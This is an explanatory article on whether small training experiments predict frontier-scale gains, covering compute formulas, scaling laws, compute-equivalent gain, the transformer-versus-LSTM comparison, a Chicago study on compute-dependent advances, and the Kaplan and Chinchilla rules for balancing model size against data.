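# Do small-scale experiments show which AI training ideas pay off at frontier scale?

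## How a small run can inform a large one

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A training run is the computation that sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers its predictions depend on. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer works through a very large body of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining loss is the model's error on text it never trained on, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises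 tasks and the training process rewards success.

Researchers have many ideas for improving training: new architectures (the layout of the function), new optimizers (the rule for shifting the parameters), and new ways of choosing the text. Nobody can afford to try each one at full size, so developers test ideas in small runs and extrapolate. "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing," Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An idea transfers if its benefit in small runs still holds in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," as quoted in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI.

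### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the training compute of a run is the total number of them. For most language models a short formula comes close enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute in FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

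Frontier runs are far larger. Epoch AI puts the largest known one, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. But in December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the company's biggest models to have used more. Either way, 10²⁶ FLOPs is a fair round number for a frontier run.

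Test runs use many orders of magnitude less compute than frontier runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, one part in 2.5 billion of Grok 4's total. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested optimizers on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, models of those sizes need between 4 × 10¹⁸ and 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A series of runs like these, each larger than the last, is called a model ladder. Researchers use it to see a trend before they pay for the large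 run.

A small run costs far less than a large one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOPs into dollars using a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed a run achieves and the hourly rental price. At 30% of peak and $2 an hour, both within the paper's ranges for pretraining, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $190 million. A run of 10²⁰ FLOPs costs about $190.

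### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such a curve, giving loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. The version that matters most here is

loss = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 for their web text. The rest is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its level, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%.

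Researchers usually convert a new method's reduction in loss into compute, because a loss difference means little by itself. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C) rather than a single number. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

The formula for f follows in a few lines. Let the reducible loss be a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one, with the same E for both. Equal loss means

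a × C^(−α) = b × (C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a constant, (a/b)^(1/α). The two reducible-loss curves are then parallel lines on log-log axes, and the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If the exponents differ, the lines have different slopes and the gain changes with C. The idea is a scale-dependent improvement if the gain grows with C.

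If the old method has an exponent of 0.05, the new one has an exponent of 0.055, and the two perform equally at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the power of C is 1 − 0.05/0.055, or about 0.091. The gain therefore grows by a factor of 1.23 for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Old method's compute (FLOPs) | New method's reducible loss at the same compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.3% higher | 0.66 |
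| 10¹⁸ | 1.2% higher | 0.81 |
| 10¹⁹ | equal | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1% lower | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 2.3% lower | 1.5 |
| 10²³ | 4.5% lower | 2.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 7.7% lower | 4.3 |

At frontier scale, the new method is about 4.3 times more efficient than the old one when the old one uses 10²⁶ FLOPs. That would reduce the cost of a $190 million run to $44 million. If the new method uses 10²⁶ FLOPs instead, the old one needs 5 times as much compute to match it. In runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the two methods differ by about 1% of reducible loss, and the new one is worse below 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

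### Why one percent matters

Because loss falls slowly with compute, a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. If loss follows C^(−α), where C is compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues give the example of an exponent of 0.05, for which a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. That figure is a first-order approximation, and the exact calculation shows that lowering the loss by 2% takes about 50% more compute.

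This version leaves out the irreducible loss. Including it means that the same percentage cut in total loss takes a larger multiple of compute in a large run than in a small one. The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093. At 10¹⁷ FLOPs it gives a total loss of about 4.2, and a 2% cut in that total takes 1.5 times the compute. Extended to 10²³ FLOPs, the same curve gives a loss of about 2.5, of which 1.9 is irreducible. A 2% cut in the total is then an 8% cut in the reducible part, and it takes about 2.5 times the compute.

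An error of a percent or two in the measured loss can create the appearance of a sizable gain or hide a real one. Such errors can come from chance differences between runs or from tuning one method more carefully than the other. The best-known hyperparameter, a setting that people choose themselves or find by search, is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. If researchers tune it for their own method but leave the baseline, the existing method, on its old settings, the new idea will look better than it is.

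The crossover point, where the two losses are equal, is even more sensitive to error. In the worked example, if the ratio of the losses is off by 1% at every size, the crossover point moves by a factor of about seven.

### What can happen to a gain

Put in terms of the two curves, an idea that looks interesting in small runs can go several ways:

- Its gain stays constant. The exponents match, and one careful comparison at any size is enough to measure it.
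- Its gain grows, because the new method's exponent is larger. A single comparison then says little about the frontier, and researchers need several sizes to find the slope. The idea may even start out behind.
- Its gain shrinks but is still worth having in the largest run anyone plans.
- Its gain reverses. Let the old method have the exponent 0.055 and the new one 0.05, with a gain of 1.5 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The advantage disappears near 6 × 10²⁰, and by 10²⁶ the new method needs 3.3 times as much compute as the old.
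- The wrong measurement hides what the gain is doing.

Two power laws with different exponents always cross somewhere, so whether a gain only shrinks or also reverses depends on whether they cross within the compute that a developer can buy. Real curves can be less regular. Gundlach and colleagues calculate one case, a change in the balance between model size and data, where the gap between the methods first narrows and then widens. They also note that if a method stops improving altogether, no amount of compute lets it match a better one, so the gain is undefined.

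A gain that looks constant across small runs may still grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to their modern transformer and 0.089 to one with 2017-style components. They treat the difference as negligible, and across their small runs it is. With those exponents, however, the formula gives a gain that grows by a factor of 2.4 between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOPs. Imperfect tuning could easily produce such a small difference in exponents, so this is not evidence that the gain really grows. But runs of this size cannot rule out modest growth.

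Qiu and colleagues found that three newer optimizers kept a speedup of about 1.4 times over AdamW, the standard optimizer, in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the learning rate and a related setting changed with model size by the right rule. With the wrong rule, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. Someone who saw only those runs would have wrongly concluded that the optimizers stop helping at larger sizes.

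The metric may also not suit the idea being tested. Loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so losses from different datasets or tokenizers are hard to compare. Counting FLOPs misses the benefit of changes that make the same arithmetic run faster or keep a long run stable. Pretraining loss is an easily measured proxy for what the developer wants the model to do, and it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

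Improvements can also yield less together than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their modern transformer. Based on each component's gain alone, the four together should have improved performance by a factor of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. An idea tested by itself in a small run can therefore help less in a large one simply because the large one already contains other improvements that provide some of the same benefit.

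### Visible, predictable, discoverable

People who ask whether small experiments work often have different things in mind, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A gain is visible in small runs if the new method beats the old one there by more than the error of the test. In the worked example, the gain is not visible near 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose gain grows with scale may look modest in small runs, so developers may struggle to recognise it before they have used a lot of compute. A gain that is easy to see in small runs can also turn into a loss in large ones.

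To predict how the gain will change with scale, developers need to estimate the slopes, which requires a ladder of runs at different sizes. Suppose the ladder in the worked example runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs, with an independent error of 1% in the comparison at each end. The estimated difference between the exponents, truly 0.005, would then be uncertain by about 0.002 either way. Even if the crossover were known exactly, the predicted gain at 10²⁶ FLOPs would range from about 2.5 to about 7. That is precise enough to justify a larger test but too imprecise to plan a budget around.

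Longer extrapolations are less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from runs below 10¹⁸ FLOPs to about 10²², where they estimate that current methods give a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, the architecture that transformers replaced. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the curve fixed at its measured value at 10¹⁶, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. A further doubt about the study, raised in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that whether a gain depends on compute may itself depend on the range of compute studied. More precise measurements within a small range would not resolve that doubt.

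In small runs, measuring a method that somebody already believes in is much easier than finding it among many candidates. Screening means testing many ideas in small runs and promoting only the best to larger ones. A screen at 10¹⁷ FLOPs would reject the new method in the worked example, because at that scale it needs about 1.5 times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues allow that real algorithms of this kind may exist.

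Some training ideas don't help small models, even though they help larger ones. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that training for step-by-step reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, though it became very important later. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can't improve a model that never succeeds. People may well have such an idea early, but they can't learn from a small run that it is a good one.

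Research taste is skill at choosing ideas and experiments worth pursuing and at interpreting the results. Experiment compute is compute used to test ideas, not to do final training runs or serve users.

Developers already spend heavily on compute for experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest is an upper limit on spending on experiments, because it also covers making synthetic data and training models that are never released. How much of that spending research taste could replace depends partly on which ideas are left to find. Forethought argues that if an idea's gain grows with compute, larger experiments make the gain easier to spot, even against a carefully tuned baseline, so a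 researcher with more compute needs less taste.

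## The transformer and the LSTM: a gain that grew with compute

The change from the LSTM to the transformer is the best-measured case of a gain that grows with compute. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time. Anything it uses from earlier text has to fit in its state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates after each token. A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every token. In self-attention, each position takes a weighted average of what other positions hold, with weights that the model computes from the text.

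Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation. One of their arguments for it was speed. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, so a chip can't process the tokens of a training text in parallel. They also argued that a network learns a connection between distant words more easily if the signal has a short path. In an LSTM, information from 100 tokens back has to persist through 100 updates of the state, while self-attention links any two positions in one step. Only the path argument bears on a comparison at equal FLOPs, because parallel processing reduces training time but not the number of FLOPs.

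### Looking for a 22,000-fold improvement

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published results of many language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months and fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate for the transformer was a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a log scale, that gain is about a fifth of the total reduction.

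Gundlach and colleagues went looking for the 22,000 in the laboratory. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the components turned out to be worth less than a factor of two:

- Rotary position encoding, a way of marking where each token stands, gained 1.44 over the 2017 method.
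- SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function inside each layer, gained 1.17.
- Normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gained 1.87 when it came before each layer's main operation instead of after it.
- The choice of schedule for the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

If separate gains multiply, these changes and the switch from the LSTM should together have produced a 21.7-fold gain. At the same loss, the measured gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM was 7.9-fold.

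Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the shortfall with a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Removing one component from a modern transformer may do similar damage, so the test would overestimate how much the component added when it was new.

The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. The prediction of 21.7 includes the four newer components described earlier (3.55 predicted, 1.33 measured), so the two comparisons are not independent. Both measured gains also come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33, which makes the shortfall smaller, and 5.9 instead of 7.9, which makes it larger. All four measured gains are still below the product of the individual gains, so multiplying the gains of ideas tested one at a time will probably overestimate their combined gain.

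The experiments therefore left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained. For things they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues used rough figures from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which each token uses only part of the network), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. These brought the total to about 76, which still left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

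### Two slopes

They concluded that the missing factor doesn't exist at small scale. They trained a series of transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and a series of LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each. The reducible loss fell with compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

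At a loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, its advantage over the LSTM is the factor of 7.9 already mentioned. At a lower loss, the advantage is a factor of 29. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, when the transformer appeared, it is about 77. For 2023 training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer is a factor of 352.

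The gain from a second change, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, also grew with compute and contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything whose gain stayed constant with scale contributes another factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the gains gives a total of about 3,360, and the estimate it was meant to explain is 6.5 times larger. The two scale-dependent changes together account for a factor of 1,309, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress to them. That share is log 1,309 divided by log 3,360, since logarithms are the natural way to divide up a product.

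If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, much of what looked like a series of inventions was one invention whose benefit increased as training runs got larger. Steven Byrnes gives a simple example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the field switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of its runs. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, measuring progress against the LSTM will show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

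Whether we measure any progress can therefore depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers of the same date. Forethought makes a related comparison using an earlier version of the study. The total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

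### How far the curves stretch

The argument relies on extrapolation from tiny runs, the very practice it is supposed to inform us about, and the extrapolation goes further than the usual description suggests. The largest LSTM was trained with about 10¹⁷ FLOPs. According to the published fits, it reached a loss of about 4.8, which the modern transformer reaches with roughly a fourteenth of the compute. So the figure of 29 already seems to depend on extending the LSTM's curve past its last measurement.

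The 2023 figure depends far more on extrapolation. On these curves, an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs would have a loss of about 2.7, and an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it. Nobody has trained such an LSTM. The figure holds only if the LSTM's curve stays straight for eight orders of magnitude past the data, and the transformer's for about five.

The statistical error of the fits is small. Gundlach and colleagues give the exponents to within 0.001, but say that tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss introduce larger uncertainties. Their test of the exponent gap shows how much the slope matters. Changing the gap by 25% gives the range quoted earlier, from 485 to 35,860, if the LSTM's curve stays at its measured value, and totals from 17 to 2.16 million if the curve's coefficient stays fixed instead. The second range is too pessimistic because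 it also moves the curve away from observed losses, but even the first covers a factor of 74.

The comparison was fair to the LSTM in some ways. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, testing eight values at eleven widths in short trial runs and fitting a rule for the sizes in between. They left out dropout, a standard LSTM setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because their LSTM did better without it (a loss of 5.9, against 6.5 with it). Keeping the LSTM at one layer while the transformers grew deeper does not appear to have handicapped it, since two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size the researchers tried and also had a smaller exponent.

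Other choices are harder to judge. During training, the error signal in the LSTM travelled back through only 32 tokens, so the model had little chance to learn to use anything earlier. The texts were 128 tokens long, which is very short by current standards and probably hurt the transformer, whose supposed strength is connecting distant tokens. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little written on how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find an LSTM that scales better.

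The formula also assumes that both architectures have the same irreducible loss, 1.9, although every LSTM in the study finished with a loss far above that. Published estimates for similar web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0, and refitting with values from 1.6 to 2.2 changes the total much less than changing the slopes does. But each refit still uses the same value for both architectures. An LSTM that never learns to use distant text could level off at a higher loss. The transformer's advantage would then grow faster than the formula predicts, and below a certain loss there would be no LSTM to compare it with.

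The total fell from 6,930 in the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML to 3,360 in the latest version of the paper. The share due to scale-dependent changes stayed about the same. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the study, gave 91% for the compute of 2025, while the figure was "close to 90%" in the conference abstract and 88% in the latest version. This stability is less reassuring than it seems, because the share is calculated from logarithms, and halving a number in the thousands barely changes its logarithm.

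Rough agreement with the 22,000 also doesn't confirm the prediction, because the estimate is so uncertain and the predicted range so wide that the two would probably have overlapped anyway. Anson Ho, the first author of that estimate, accepts much of the argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but calls the extrapolation heroic. He also reports a criticism by the economist Parker Whitfill that the original method might overstate the yearly growth rate by as much as nine times. Ho thinks that better training data explains a large part of the measured progress, which would leave less of it for the slopes to explain.

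Within the measured range, the transformer's curve is still steeper than the LSTM's, by much more than the fitting error. Ordinary tuning mistakes are also unlikely to explain all of a difference this large, though they could explain the 0.004 gap between the modern transformer and its 2017-style version.

Finding the improvement also took little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a model from 2017, with about 12 hours for each full ladder. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as to use. Their own experiments suggest that discovery would still be easy, at least for this improvement. If their fits can be trusted, one ladder for each architecture, or about a day on those eight chips, is enough to show that the transformer has the better slope. The 88% figure depends on the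 same fits.

### The Chicago study

A group at the University of Chicago had reached a stronger conclusion some months earlier. Henry Josephson presented the work in May 2025, motivated by the question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separated compute-independent advances, which help at small scale and keep helping as compute grows, from compute-dependent ones, which do little or nothing at low compute, or even hurt, and pay off only in large runs. The group put the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in the compute-dependent class. Multi-query attention lets parts of the attention mechanism share stored data, so a model needs less memory when it generates text.

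Josephson describes running the tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes together produced a gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson took the transformer's gain, 10 to 50 times, from the literature. Josephson concluded that the largest advances in history "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate", which would make it hard for AI systems to improve themselves without ever larger training runs.

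*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, but reports model sizes of about 50 million and 110 million parameters instead. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the number the full-size version of the code needs to converge. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model took.

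| Change | Class | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some of the earlier ones) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic, arranged to run faster) | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
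| The last three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as a sign of compute-dependence because the results are poor in the small model and roughly neutral in the larger one. One problem with this reading is that the bottom row changes just as much in the other direction. An advance counts as compute-independent if it gives similar gains at both levels of compute, but the combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size.

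The 110M column is also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542). By the study's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, so their listed gains of 0.93 and 0.96 contradict those losses. Judged by loss alone, sparse attention did better in the larger model than layer normalization, which has a listed gain of 1.42.

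Multi-query attention was adopted to speed up generation, not to train better models, so training loss is the wrong thing to measure for it, even with clean numbers. In the original 2019 experiments, which Sanderson and colleagues summarise, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in the part of the model that writes the output, and left translation quality about the same. Timing generation in a small model was enough to show this twelvefold speedup. Sparse attention is meant for very long texts, so its benefit probably depends more on text length than on training compute.

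The conclusion rests mostly on advances that Sanderson and colleagues didn't test. They didn't implement mixture of experts or train an LSTM to compare with the transformer. They calculated the transformer's gain, 20 to 50, from the original translation results.

### What was visible in 2017

Those translation results came from small runs. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in 12 hours on eight chips, and the larger one in three and a half days. At the rates used earlier for a frontier run, the base model's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs would cost about $6 today. Their results for English to German, scored in BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, higher being better), compare as follows:

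| System | BLEU | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| An earlier mixture-of-experts system | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Several GNMT models combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Several convolutional models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat the single LSTM system with a seventh of the compute and the combined system with about 1/55. The second comparison overstates the transformer's gain because combining models uses compute inefficiently. The first understates it because the transformer also scored better. A true gain of some tens of times is plausible. That is compatible with the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for that year, though their estimate uses a language model's loss and this comparison uses a translation score.

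English to French was less one-sided. The base transformer scored 38.1, below GNMT's 39.9, but GNMT had used 42 times as much compute. The big transformer scored 41.8 and beat every other system in the comparison, including combined ones that had used about 50 times as much. (Sanderson and colleagues attach the figure of 7.7 × 10¹⁹ to French. It belongs to German, where the comparison does support a gain of more than 20.)

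Soon after the Chicago study appeared, critics pointed out that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first showed their worth in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, seven orders of magnitude below a frontier run today. The original transformer paper supports this for the transformer and mixture of experts, and the 2019 tests of multi-query attention used the same English-to-German task. A gain can therefore grow with compute and still be easy to find in a small run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* partly accepts this, saying that people may often first identify compute-dependent advances in smaller experiments, and that the compute-dependent class describes where the largest benefits appear.

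For the transformer, the point holds well below 10¹⁹ FLOPs. On the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM is better only below about 10¹³ FLOPs, less than a fiftieth of what their smallest transformer used. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the transformer is ahead by a factor of about eight, far more than a one or two percent error in loss could produce. In a test at that scale, the transformer would have ranked above every other change they tested. Its measured advantage would have been less than a fortieth of the one extrapolated for 2023, but a developer who then tried the best idea in a larger run would soon discover that the test had underestimated it.

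Josephson had already partly answered this in a reply to the researcher Tom Davidson, who argued that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. An experiment that leading labs now call small may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is a lot by the standards of a few years ago or of anyone outside those labs. Experiments of that size could be enough to identify compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs. This is a reasonable point about who can do the research, but it abandons the claim that finding the largest advances requires frontier compute.

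The critics' three examples also have a weakness, because they are famous for having worked and were published because they worked in runs that researchers could do at the time. An idea that loses to its baseline at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and wins at 10²⁴ would have looked like a failure in 2017, and probably nobody would have written it up. Large single advances are also likely to be the easiest to notice. The transformer therefore shows that a scale-dependent gain can be found with little compute, but not how many others were tried in small runs and dropped.

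## How large a model should be for its data: one extrapolation that failed and one that held

For about two years, the field relied on a wrong extrapolation to decide how to divide training compute between model size and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters on a fixed budget means halving the tokens. The loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't learn as much as it could from the text and one that is too large trains on too little of it. Developers need to know how that best size grows with compute.

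### Two rules

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size N grows as C^0.73 and the best dataset size D as C^0.27, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer who follows this rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger.

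In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that the optimal numbers of parameters and training tokens each grow as compute raised to a power close to 0.5, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each. This is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it.

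For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives a model with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 36 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens. The 2020 formula is N = 1.3 billion × K^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and K is the least compute that could reach the same loss, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At the batch size (tokens processed per update) that Kaplan and colleagues recommend, a run uses about twice that minimum. The budget is 11.6 units, so K is 5.8, K^0.73 is 3.6, and N is 4.7 billion. Training takes about 6N FLOPs per token, so dividing 10²¹ by 6N gives the 36 billion tokens.

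The gap widens quickly when the exponents carry both answers to larger budgets:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 4.7 billion parameters, 36 billion tokens | 2.9 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens |
| 5.8 × 10²³ | 480 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 67 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ | 21 trillion parameters, 0.8 trillion tokens | 0.9 trillion parameters, 18 trillion tokens |

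Developers moved in the direction the 2020 rule recommended, though they didn't follow it exactly. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by using Gopher's compute budget, the middle row of the table, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and stored its parameters more precisely during training, so its lead may not come entirely from the new rule. A second test, at 10²¹ FLOPs, compared two models with the same proportions, batch size and peak learning rate, and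 the smaller one again did better. The new rule came partly from a grid of runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so Chinchilla was also an extrapolation, by a factor of nearly 200 in compute.

### Why the small runs misled

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

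Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for very little. They reproduced the 2020 method with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then made corrections one at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction, on two collections of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row uses a constant learning rate after warmup.

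| Correction | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2020 method) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting point is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then adjusted for having used one batch size throughout.

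The largest correction is to how parameters are counted. A language model has an embedding table, with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and an output layer of the same size that scores every token. Kaplan and colleagues left these out because the trends looked cleaner without them. Their vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. In a model with two layers and a width of 128 (each token's row holds 128 numbers), the table has 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the model has 0.4 million, so their count leaves out 94% of the parameters. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, it leaves out about 5%.

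Leaving the table out of the parameter count raises the exponent for small models. If models keep their proportions as they grow, the table grows with the width and the rest of the network with the cube of the width. In the smallest models the table holds nearly all the parameters, so the true size grows with the width. If the 2022 rule is right, tokens should grow in step with true size, and therefore also with the width. A researcher who ignores the table then sees parameters growing as width³ and compute, which is proportional to parameters times tokens, growing as width⁴. The counted parameters therefore grow as the counted compute to the power 3/4, close to the 0.73 of the 2020 rule.

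Pearce and Song (2024) worked this out in full in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They generated artificial training curves from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted, over the model sizes used in 2020, and left the embeddings out of the parameter counts. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

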